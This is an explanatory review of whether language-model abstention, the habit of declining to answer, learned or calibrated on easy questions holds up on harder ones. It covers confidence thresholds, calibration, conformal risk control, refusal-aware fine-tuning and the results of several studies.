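# Do abstention habits learned on easy examples survive on harder problems?

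## What abstention is and what makes a question harder

A language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, usually answers whatever question it receives. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Developers can train models to abstain, and they mostly use questions whose answers are easy to check.

Suppose that a developer trains a small model on grade-school word problems, with a reward for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones and zero for "I don't know". The model ends up answering most such problems and declining a few. A user then gives it a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and the problem is far beyond it. The model may reply "I don't know", as the developer intended. It may instead produce a page of fluent algebra and a wrong result, since in training it answered nearly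 everything that looked like mathematics. (The model has to be a small one for the example to work. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks at the Olympiad in July 2026.)

The case matters in practice because labels, the reference answers against which developers check a model's output, are cheap and mostly right for easy questions but scarce and less reliable for hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that people who hold or are studying for a doctorate can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and left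 689 undecided. On the items with a faulty question or answer, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repair. Wrong labels are particularly harmful in abstention training because they mark right answers as mistakes, which teaches the model to decline questions it can answer.

Labels on easy questions contain errors too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found 27 faulty items in a sample of 300 from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. To reduce the checking, they ran several leading models and inspected by hand only the questions that at least one model got wrong. This saves work only where models nearly always agree with the answer key, so it helps little with the hardest questions. Researchers therefore commonly train with full solutions for easy tasks and only the questions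 for hard ones, as *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) does. Labels for hard questions may become even scarcer, because people stop being reliable supervisors once models approach or pass human performance, as *Trust Functions* (2026) notes.

### Measuring abstention

A system often decides whether to abstain by using a confidence score, which is any number used to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If the score is below a threshold, the system does not answer. It may simply decline, or it may defer, which means passing the question to a person or a stronger model. The invented example below has ten questions and a threshold of 70%.

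| Question | Confidence score | Model's best answer | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | right | answers |
| 2 | 92% | right | answers |
| 3 | 90% | right | answers |
| 4 | 88% | wrong | answers |
| 5 | 85% | right | answers |
| 6 | 80% | wrong | answers |
| 7 | 60% | right | abstains |
| 8 | 40% | wrong | abstains |
| 9 | 30% | wrong | abstains |
| 10 | 20% | wrong | defers to a teacher |

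Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, here six of ten, or 60%. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers, here two of six, or 33%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) represents the decision as a function g(x) that equals 1 when the system answers question x and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is then the probability that g(x) = 1, and selective risk is the expected error given that g(x) = 1. On question 7, the system abstained although the model's answer was right, which is called over-refusal.

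How well a threshold can work depends on two properties of the confidence score, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. On the six answered questions, the average score is 88% and the accuracy is 67%, so this model is overconfident, though ten questions are far too few to judge a real one. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high the scores are overall. The table contains 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher score in 22 of them. This proportion, 0.88, is called the AUROC. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

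The two can change independently. Subtracting 20 points from every score lowers average confidence on those six questions to 68%, almost exactly their accuracy, and leaves the ranking at 0.88. But if the threshold stays at 70%, the model now answers only questions 1 to 3. Selective risk drops to zero, coverage halves to 30%, and question 5 becomes an over-refusal, as question 7 already was.

### Three reasons to abstain

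Some questions have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions have an answer that the model lacks, such as the result of an election held after its training data ends. And some, like the Olympiad problem, require reasoning the model cannot carry out, even if it knows every fact involved. The dog's owner can supply the weight and a search engine can supply the election result, but neither kind of help solves the Olympiad problem.

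The literature does not always draw these distinctions. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), separates properties of the question from limits of the model, but it groups missing facts and failed reasoning together as limits of the model. AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, in six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated knowledge, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. Outdated knowledge involves missing facts, while the other five groups involve defects or open points in the question itself. None of the six groups consists of questions that are merely too hard. This is true even of the mathematics questions, most of which Kirichenko and colleagues made by deleting the information before the final question in existing problems.

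Training studies also often focus on unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable queries and explain what is wrong with them. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains on questions about dated events, some of which cannot be answered from the accompanying text. Its reward function gives 1 for "No Answer" when no answer exists. When an answer does exist, "No Answer" and a completely wrong guess both score zero for content, while a partly right guess gets partial credit. A model can therefore never gain by declining an answerable question, however hard, so success in such training is weak evidence about the Olympiad case.

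Results about unanswerable questions are still cited for broader claims. Zhou and colleagues themselves cite AbstentionBench, alongside another study, for the claim that models answer confidently both when they lack knowledge and when a question has no answer. Common measures can also hide the difference between these two cases. Wen and colleagues define abstention precision as the share of a system's abstentions made on questions labelled as calling for abstention. If only unanswerable questions get that label, and all ten questions in the table above have answers, the precision is zero, even though three of the four abstentions prevented errors.

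Whether a failure should be labeled as missing facts or failed reasoning depends on the model as well as the question, so further training can make these labels out of date. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows one way to separate the possible causes of abstention. It uses 1,000 questions that all have answers, and compares abstention with separate estimates of how difficult each question is, how confident the model is, and how accessible relevant outside knowledge is.

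### What makes a question hard

The most familiar measures of difficulty come from people. Hase and colleagues used six of these: school grade, expert ratings, type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. They added a seventh measure based on how well models predict the answer after training on varying amounts of data. On GSM8K, they counted problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with each other.

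A more direct measure is the model's own success rate. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran a model eight times on each GSM8K test problem before abstention training and counted how often it was right. This rate matters most for abstention because a model should decline the questions *it* is likely to get wrong. But eight runs give a noisy estimate. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time will get it right in all eight runs about 6% of the time.

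Item response theory, a method from educational testing, pools results from many test-takers. In its simplest form each question i has a difficulty βᵢ, each test-taker j has an ability θⱼ, and the probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It is 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and 12% when it is two units below. Fitting the formula to a table of right and wrong answers estimates the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for six test sets in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, with thousands of language models as the test-takers (5,870 on GSM8K), to study whether training at one level of difficulty helps at another.

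Difficulty scores based on models' results often had little to do with human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Longer answers went with harder questions on MATH (0.56) but with easier ones on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test (−0.28). One explanation is that a school grade reflects when pupils learn a topic, while a model may have read thousands of texts on an advanced topic and still fail at counting. A long solution made up of routine steps may also be easier than a short one that depends on a single idea. Scores pooled across models can mislead too, because a question that most models get wrong may be easy for the model being tested. A claim that abstention "fails on harder questions" therefore needs to specify whether the questions are harder for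 people, for most models, or for the model being tested.

Measures of difficulty can also be circular. Salem and colleagues sorted questions into easy, medium and hard by the same confidence score that their system used for abstaining, so "hard" questions were low-confidence by definition. They noticed this and repeated the test using a different model's score to measure difficulty.

### Harder questions and different questions

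A difficulty shift occurs when the test questions are of the same kind as the training questions but the model succeeds on them less often. Going from two-step to eight-step word problems is close to a pure example. A domain shift is a change of subject or format, such as going from mathematics to medicine, and it can leave the success rate unchanged. The Olympiad problem involves both shifts, because it is harder and requires a proof, whereas the training problems required a number. If the model fails to abstain there, we cannot tell from the failure alone which shift caused it.

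Salem and colleagues tested the effects of difficulty and domain separately. To test difficulty, they used one set of science questions and raised the share of hard ones from a third to a half. To test domain, they chose a threshold on one test set and applied it to another. Zhou and colleagues' data also include easy and hard versions of the same task, so they allow a comparison by difficulty, but the abstentions they reward are still for questions that have no answer.

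### How training produces abstention, and how it goes wrong

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. To teach abstention, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, replaces its wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know", and trains the model on the edited set. Wen and colleagues report that this improves abstention but can also make models refuse questions they should answer, and that researchers disagree about whether the skill carries over to other subjects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) lists poor transfer across domains as a known weakness. The examples reflect what one model could do on one set of questions at one moment. They don't specify which feature of a question should trigger abstention, and topic or phrasing may predict the "I don't know" responses as well as difficulty does.

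Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses and makes the better-scored ones more likely. In Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention experiment, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 3, p must exceed 75%. For each problem, the algorithm sampled eight responses and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In theory, this rewards abstention exactly where the model is unlikely to be right. But every update changes the same model, so training it to abstain on one problem can also make it more likely to abstain on others.

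Even on grade-school problems, before any shift in difficulty, the model abstained too little or too much depending on the penalty for wrong answers. The starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right on about 70% of the training problems it answered, so answering and abstaining score equally on average at a penalty of 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, two runs abstained on 1% and 3% of new problems, and they still answered most of the problems where abstaining would have scored better on average. With four times the 2.34 penalty, both runs abstained on at least 99%, including every problem the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. A run at 1.25 times the 2.34 penalty was more selective. It abstained on 11% of the problems the model had solved at most five times in eight, and on 1% of the rest.

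A model that answers almost every question makes more errors as the questions get harder. If it can solve one Olympiad problem in ten and answers them all, its selective risk is 90%. The opposite failure, abstaining on everything, can happen when training contains too few hard questions that the model can answer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes how this happens in models that answer from supplied documents. When the documents are inadequate, the model is rewarded simply for abstaining, but when they are adequate, it must both accept them and answer correctly to be rewarded. The proposed remedy is to add irrelevant documents to adequate ones, so that training includes questions that look difficult but are still answerable.

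Blanket abstention is also easy to mistake for good judgement. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors on a test that contains only problems it cannot solve. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes some hard problems the model would have solved had it tried.

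## When a confidence threshold set on easy questions holds on hard ones

The simplest way to extend abstention from easy questions to hard ones is to keep the same threshold. A developer uses grade-school problems, which are cheap to label, to work out how confident the model must be before its answers are worth having, and then applies that threshold to Olympiad problems. Whether this works depends almost entirely on the confidence score. The threshold itself carries over, for a reason that goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition.

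### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the same form as Bottman and Oblomkov's training rewards. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability p of a right answer exceeds L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, and 80% if it loses four times as much.

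Statements of Chow's rule usually count penalties instead of points. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and c to abstaining, so the best policy is to abstain whenever the most probable label has probability at most 1 − c. This matches the points version, where abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1 + L less. Dividing both differences by 1 + L sets the penalty for an error to 1 and gives c = 1/(1 + L), so the threshold 1 − c is again L/(1 + L).

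Neither version includes the difficulty of the question, so when the stakes are equal, the best threshold for easy questions is also the best for hard ones. If wrong answers lose 4 points, an answer with an 85% chance of being right is worth giving, whether the problem comes from a primary school or the Olympiad. Different stakes can change the threshold. In the 2023 formulation, c can vary from one input to the next, and a developer who thinks that errors on hard medical questions do more harm should raise L for those questions.

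The rule applies to the true probability p, though, and a system has only a confidence score. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p lies, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%. A score can therefore be very inaccurate on hard questions and still produce the right decisions, as long as it puts each question on the correct side of the threshold.

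### How the score can fail on hard questions

The same confidence score may mean lower accuracy on hard questions. If overconfidence grows with difficulty, answers given 80% confidence might be right 80% of the time on easy problems and 55% of the time on hard ones. More confident answers to hard questions can still be more likely to be right. For example, hard answers given 93% confidence might be right 80% of the time, and the developer would then only have to raise the threshold for hard questions from 80% to 93%.

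The problem is worse when the score no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones, because then no threshold separates them. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The score was the probability a model gave its chosen answer. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 87% of the questions, with an average AUROC of 0.86. Falcon 7B was right on 29%, and its AUROC of 0.52 was close to chance. Across the models, accuracy correlated with AUROC (0.83) but not significantly with calibration error.

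The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't establish that ranking also gets worse for a single model as questions get harder. Results from two of the five test sets suggest that difficulty isn't the only factor affecting ranking. Average accuracy was 59% on WinoGrande, a set of deliberately tricky sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and 58% on HellaSwag, but the average AUROC was 0.58 on WinoGrande and 0.68 on HellaSwag.

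Finally, the model may be able to answer too few hard questions safely. Salem and colleagues set an error budget of 10% and found that Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, two small open models, got more than 56% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong. No threshold could certify a useful share of the answers, so the system declined almost every question. That was correct under the budget, and only a more capable model or a looser budget would let the system answer more.

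### Why a harder mix of questions lowers accuracy

Suppose that, at a fixed confidence threshold, a model gets 95% of its answers to easy questions right and 70% of its answers to hard ones. Its overall accuracy then depends on what share of its answers are to hard questions.

| Answered questions | Calculation | Accuracy | Average points if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% | 90% | 0.50 |
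| 20% easy, 80% hard | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% | 75% | −0.25 |

Both rows use the same model and threshold. A developer who saw only the 90% in the first row would have no reason to expect the result in the second, where the system scores lower than it would by declining every question.

The percentages in the table refer to answered questions. A reasonable confidence score makes the system decline more of the hard questions, so they make up a smaller share of answered questions than of incoming ones. Suppose the system answers 90% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones. Its answered questions are then an 80/20 mix of easy and hard when a third of incoming questions are hard, and a 20/80 mix when eight in nine are. Accuracy therefore still falls as hard questions become more common, but it takes a larger share of them to cause the same loss.

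Calibrating the score within each level of difficulty would prevent this. If every answer in the example had a confidence of 90%, the score would be perfectly calibrated on the 80/20 mix, where 90% of the answers are right. But it would be too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones, and these errors would stop cancelling out as soon as the mix changed. A score calibrated at each level would give the easy answers 95% and the hard ones 70%. With a threshold of 80%, the system would decline the hard questions and stay at 95% accuracy on either mix, although it would answer far fewer questions on the second.

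Let P(right | s, d) be the probability that an answer with confidence score s to a question of difficulty d is right. If this probability equals s at every difficulty, each answer scoring above a threshold τ has at least probability τ of being right. The expected accuracy of these answers is therefore at least τ, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions.

Ordinary calibration checks pool all the questions, so they can miss miscalibration on the hard ones. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, measured the calibration of LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pooled calibration error was smaller than the error in most of the individual subjects, because overconfidence in some offset underconfidence in others. They divided the questions by subject rather than by difficulty, but errors on easy and hard questions can cancel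 in the same way.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a family of methods that choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The developer sets an error budget, runs the model on a calibration set of labelled questions kept out of training, and uses the results to pick the threshold. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version that works as follows:

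- For each candidate threshold, count how many calibration questions the system would answer and how many of those answers are wrong.
- Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck in a small sample.
- Choose the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping this bound within the budget. If no threshold qualifies, report that the budget is unattainable.

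Small calibration sets usually have too few answered questions to meet the confidence bound. If the true error rate is 10%, the chance of 28 correct answers in a row is 5.2%, and the chance of 29 is 4.7%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10% therefore needs at least 29 answered questions, all correct. Trying several thresholds requires more, because each one adds a chance of passing by luck. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, calculate that testing ten candidate thresholds requires at least 44 answers, all correct, even at 90% confidence.

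Chen and Li's own method instead controls the share of wrong answers among all questions, including those the system declines. With 300 calibration questions and a target of 6.5%, it picks a threshold that lets at most 18 wrong answers through. If a new question is shuffled in among the 300, each of the 301 is equally likely to be the new one, and at most 19 of them would get a wrong answer past the threshold if treated as the new one. The expected rate of wrong answers is therefore at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

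This argument requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which means that every order of the 301 questions is equally probable. Questions drawn at random from a single pool satisfy this. Grade-school problems followed by an Olympiad problem do not, because the Olympiad problem always comes last. Chen and Li also calculate how much such a shift can raise the rate of wrong answers that pass the threshold. For each possible threshold, they subtract the rate on the calibration questions from the rate on the new questions. The expected rate on the new questions is at most the original target plus the largest of these differences. The formula is exact but offers little help in advance, because calculating the differences requires labels for the hard questions.

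Chen and Li moved thresholds from DAPO, a set of competition problems with integer answers, to Omni-MATH, a harder set at Olympiad level. They tested two limits on response length, and many attempts reached the limit without giving an answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave wrong answers to only 5 to 6% of the DAPO problems, which was already within the 6.5% target, so the method set no threshold and accepted every completed answer. On Omni-MATH, that policy produced wrong answers to 9.8% of the problems under the shorter limit and 12.8% under the longer one. An easy calibration set can thus contain too few errors to show where to set the threshold.

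Resetting the thresholds using 300 labelled Omni-MATH problems reduced these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%. The share of problems answered correctly also fell, from 25.3% to 17.8% under the shorter limit. Omni-MATH differs from DAPO in answer format as well as difficulty, since 263 of the 300 Omni-MATH test answers were not plain integers.

Selective risk can also be high when wrong answers make up a small share of all questions. For the larger Qwen3-8B under the shorter limit, recalibration cut wrong answers from 30.3% of the Omni-MATH problems to 5.8%, well within the target. But the model answered only 16.7% of the problems correctly, so about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

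### Salem and colleagues' tests with harder questions

Salem and colleagues came closer to isolating difficulty. They took all their questions from ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions with four options each, and used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option as the confidence score. In each of 500 trials, they split the questions randomly in half, chose a threshold on one half and measured the error rate among answered questions in the other. They aimed to keep that rate at or below 10%, allowing a 5% chance of exceeding it.

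Even without a shift in difficulty, the error exceeded 10% in 9 to 11% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to their small calibration sets of about 586 questions. Their method of choosing the threshold may also contribute. It considers 100 candidate thresholds and allows each the full 5% chance of failure, whereas Dong and Shinnou divide the 5% among the candidates. Chance variation in the test half adds more failures. The baseline for judging the effect of harder questions is therefore a failure rate of 9 to 11%, rather than the nominal 5%.

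For the main test, the calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, while the test set was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. The table shows how often the error exceeded the budget. The model's own confidence score determined which questions counted as hard in the third column, and another model's score did in the last column.

| Model | No shift | Harder mix, by own score | Harder mix, by another model's score |
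|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

These figures measure how often a trial's error went over the 10% budget, not the average error. With difficulty defined by the model's own score, the average error under the harder mix was within the budget for all three models, at 9.9% for Qwen3-4B, 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.1% for Gemma-3-4B. The shift used up the safety margin, so ordinary variation between trials pushed the error over 10% much more often. The shift was also mild, because the calibration set already contained many hard questions.

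Calibrating on easy questions alone is a harsher test. When the model's own confidence score defined difficulty, the threshold chosen on easy questions produced no errors on hard ones, because the system declined all of them. That definition of difficulty guaranteed the result. For example, if questions count as easy when the model's confidence is above 90% and hard when it is below 60%, a threshold chosen from the easy questions' scores cannot be lower than 90%, so every hard question falls below it. Such a test cannot detect the most dangerous case, a hard question that the model answers wrongly with high confidence, because it would classify that question as easy.

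Salem and colleagues also repeated this test with difficulty defined by another model. This time Qwen3-4B answered some of the hard questions, and 23.3% of those answers were wrong, more than twice the budget. This is the clearest result here, and it shows that for this model, a threshold set on easy questions did not hold on hard ones. But it covers only one small model and one set of questions, and the difficulty scores came from a model rather than from people.

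Transfer from hard questions to easy ones failed in the opposite way. With difficulty again defined by the model's own score, a threshold calibrated on hard questions made the system decline every easy one. A threshold calibrated on easy questions would have let it answer them all with an error of 0.8%.

#### Separate thresholds for each level

If one threshold is too lenient for hard questions, a separate one can be set for each level of difficulty. Under the harder mix, separate thresholds reduced the share of failed trials to zero for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and to 11% for Gemma-3-4B. When the levels were based on another model's score, the shares were 2%, 2% and 7%, respectively. A system using these thresholds has to judge the difficulty of each new question, and basing that judgment on another model's score means running that model too.

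Separate thresholds also make a system answer fewer questions. Salem and colleagues' full method keeps every level within the budget at the same time and uses broader groups where a level has too little data. Without a shift, it lowered coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. To check how much of the improvement came just from answering fewer questions, they made a single threshold strict enough to match their method's coverage.

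Most of the full method's advantage disappeared when it was compared with a single threshold strict enough to match its coverage. Under the harder mix, the worst-performing level exceeded the budget equally often with both, in 1.0% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 1.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-3-4B, the strict threshold did somewhat worse, at 8.6% against 5.4%. With an ordinary single threshold, at its own higher coverage, the worst level exceeded the budget in 70 to 96% of trials across the settings, mainly because the threshold let the models answer too many questions. However, the strict threshold's coverage was taken from the full method, whereas calibration on separate levels finds a safe coverage without such help.

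Easy and medium questions made up half of the harder mix, and Qwen3-4B answered 35% of the mix under the strict threshold. If the difficulty levels were based on the model's own confidence score, as in the main test, then the questions it answered were all easy or medium. In that case, the threshold kept errors down by rejecting every hard question, and the result cannot show whether the score identifies the hard questions that the model would get right.

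### An earlier test across datasets

The problem is older than chat models. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, which drew on sources such as news articles or trivia. The new questions were harder for the model as well as from a different domain. It answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 18 to 48% of those in the other datasets.

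The model's probabilities failed as they did in the worked example. A probability of 0.6 meant about an 80% chance of being right on SQuAD but about 45% on the other datasets, so a single threshold let the model answer too many of the unfamiliar questions. This was a problem when the test mixed SQuAD questions with unfamiliar ones. When the test contained only one kind, thresholds on the raw probabilities worked about as well as the best alternative that Kamath and colleagues tried.

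As an alternative, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether the main model's answer is right. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained one version on SQuAD examples alone and another on a mixture that included examples from a second dataset, different from the one in the test. They set aside 2,000 examples from that second dataset and averaged the results over all 20 pairings of datasets.

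| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the calibrator on examples from a second dataset raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, on top of the 5.4 points from having a calibrator at all. Adding those examples to the main model's training data instead, and using its raw probabilities, gave 51.8% coverage. A modest number of unfamiliar examples therefore helped with questions from yet another source, and they helped most when used to train the calibrator. Most of the gap to a perfect ranking remained.

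The benefit was largest when the two datasets resembled each other. For HotpotQA, no other dataset helped much. Kamath and colleagues had kept only the HotpotQA questions labelled "hard", which require combining several facts, and they suggest that this requirement explains the poor transfer. HotpotQA is only one dataset, but it is the closest the study comes to testing more difficult reasoning.

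Training the model on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage cannot answer, didn't make it any better at avoiding its own mistakes either. Confidence thresholds were barely better at spotting unanswerable questions than always giving the most common response, so the two skills were separate, at least in this experiment.

Developers still apply calibrators to datasets they weren't fitted on. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits one on TriviaQA and applies it to Natural Questions without refitting, but notes that no statistical guarantee holds on the new dataset.

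### Resetting the threshold for new questions

A developer who has labels for the new questions can choose the threshold again. The number of labels needed depends on what the threshold must achieve. Plaut and colleagues picked the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions, deducting 2 points for each wrong answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions. Using only 10 labels worked much less well. The thresholds came with no guarantee of performance, and the researchers did not test them on harder questions.

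Salem and colleagues took a threshold set for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro and applied it to the easier ARC Challenge. It was too strict, and the model answered 29% of the questions. They then set a new threshold using only labelled ARC questions, with the same 10% budget.

| Labelled ARC questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

Changing the prompt can make recalibration necessary even when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, its error at the old threshold rose to 20%. Choosing a new threshold reduced the error to 7%, but also reduced coverage from 67% to 36%. The same change lowered the other two models' error at their old thresholds, so a developer can't assume that a shift will always move error in the same direction.

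Label errors in hard questions can distort the threshold. Salem and colleagues flipped some calibration labels at random, from right to wrong or the reverse. Qwen3-4B's coverage on ARC Challenge fell from 85% to 57% with 5% of the labels flipped, and to 9% with 10% flipped. Correct answers marked wrong make the model look less accurate than it is, so the method sets a stricter threshold. Expert-level questions often have label error rates in this range or above, and a developer who recalibrates on them may end up with a system that abstains on nearly every question. Real mistakes in an answer key may not be random, however. If the key repeats a common misconception that the model shares, it marks wrong answers as right, and the threshold will be too lenient.

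#### Recalibration without labels

Li and colleagues recalibrated by training a second language model to read about 20 unlabelled questions and predict how accurate the main model would be above each confidence level. They trained it on 20,000 artificial mixtures of labelled questions from different subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU with a target accuracy of 90%, the thresholds met the target on 85% of new mixtures. The better of two methods that used the same threshold for every mixture met it on 78%. Thresholds based on the 20 questions with their labels met it on only 47%, because so few answers give a very noisy estimate of accuracy.

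The method also helped on kinds of text missing from its training. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it met the 90% target for 74% of mixtures from unfamiliar sources, compared with 63% for a single threshold. But the second model has to learn from labelled examples how accuracy varies with the type of question, and Li and colleagues did not test it on questions harder than all of those examples, where it would have to extrapolate.

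Another approach gives calibration questions more weight if they resemble the new ones. In the worked example, the mix changes from 80% easy and 20% hard to 20% easy and 80% hard, so each hard answer gets a weight of 4 and each easy answer a weight of 0.25. A calibration set with 80 easy and 20 hard answers then gives an estimated accuracy of 75%, which is correct for the new mix. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for this kind of weighting if the weights have an upper limit. The margin of error grows in proportion to that limit because a few heavily weighted questions dominate the estimate. Weighting can't correct for hard questions if the calibration set contains none.

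Weighting also assumes that the developer knows the weights, and that a given question is as likely to be answered correctly in the new setting as in the old. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the first assumption matters when a system must also answer a minimum share of questions, and so cannot meet its error limit by declining nearly all of them. The method uses labelled old questions and unlabelled new ones, and either certifies a threshold or refuses to. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a threshold in 583 when it had the exact weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of those certificates was wrong. It refused on a real shift, from SQuAD to the news articles of NewsQA, and a later check suggested that no threshold could have met the error limit while answering the required share of questions.

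## Fine-tuning on one set of questions and testing abstention on another

An abstention threshold sits outside the model, so a developer can reset it when the questions change. Refusal-aware fine-tuning instead trains the model to write "I don't know", which leaves no threshold to adjust afterwards. The model's behavior on harder questions depends on what it learned from the training examples.

### How developers build the training data

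In the basic method, the developer asks the model each training question once and changes the training target to "I don't know" if the model gets it wrong.

The number of "I don't know" targets therefore depends on how hard the model finds the questions. If it gets 95% of 10,000 grade-school problems right, only 500 targets become "I don't know". If it gets 30% of 10,000 competition problems right, 7,000 do. A model trained on the easy set mostly learns to answer questions of this kind.

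The few refusal targets in an easy set are also less reliable. Some come from errors in the answer key, and others from chance failures. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time can still fail a single attempt, and the recipe then trains it to decline that problem.

A developer can raise the share of refusals without adding harder questions, for example by discarding some of the questions the model got right. Another method is to ask each question ten times and mark as uncertain the half of the questions whose answers are least consistent. But on an easy set, that half would include many questions the model can answer.

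### R-Tuning and the case for transfer

The ten-attempt method comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues' *R-Tuning* (2023), an early and influential example of this approach. Their main version kept the correct answer in every training target and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant replaced the answer with a phrase such as "It is not known" whenever the model had been wrong. They called refusal a "meta-skill", meaning that a model can learn it on some tasks and use it on others.

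To test this, they trained on questions from some subjects and tested on questions from the rest in each of two datasets. The datasets were MMLU and ParaRel, a set of short factual questions from 31 domains. In the new ParaRel domains, the largest model, LLaMA-13B, answered 30% of the questions after training with the replacement variant and got 76% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, it got 42% of all the questions right.

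The fine-tuned model also tended to answer questions that the original model got right. The original model's accuracy was 69% on the questions the fine-tuned model answered, compared with 34% on the whole set. This is evidence that abstention can carry over to new subjects.

From the published rates, we can also calculate how many good answers the tuned models lost by abstaining. The table compares each tuned model's decisions with the original model's results.

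| Model | ParaRel domains | Original model's accuracy | Declined, of questions the original got right | Answered, of questions the original got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | same as training | 36% | 12% | 20% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | new | 30% | 37% | 31% |
| LLaMA-7B | same as training | 38% | 16% | 20% |
| LLaMA-7B | new | 34% | 49% | 16% |
| LLaMA-13B | same as training | 42% | 17% | 16% |
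| LLaMA-13B | new | 34% | 40% | 14% |

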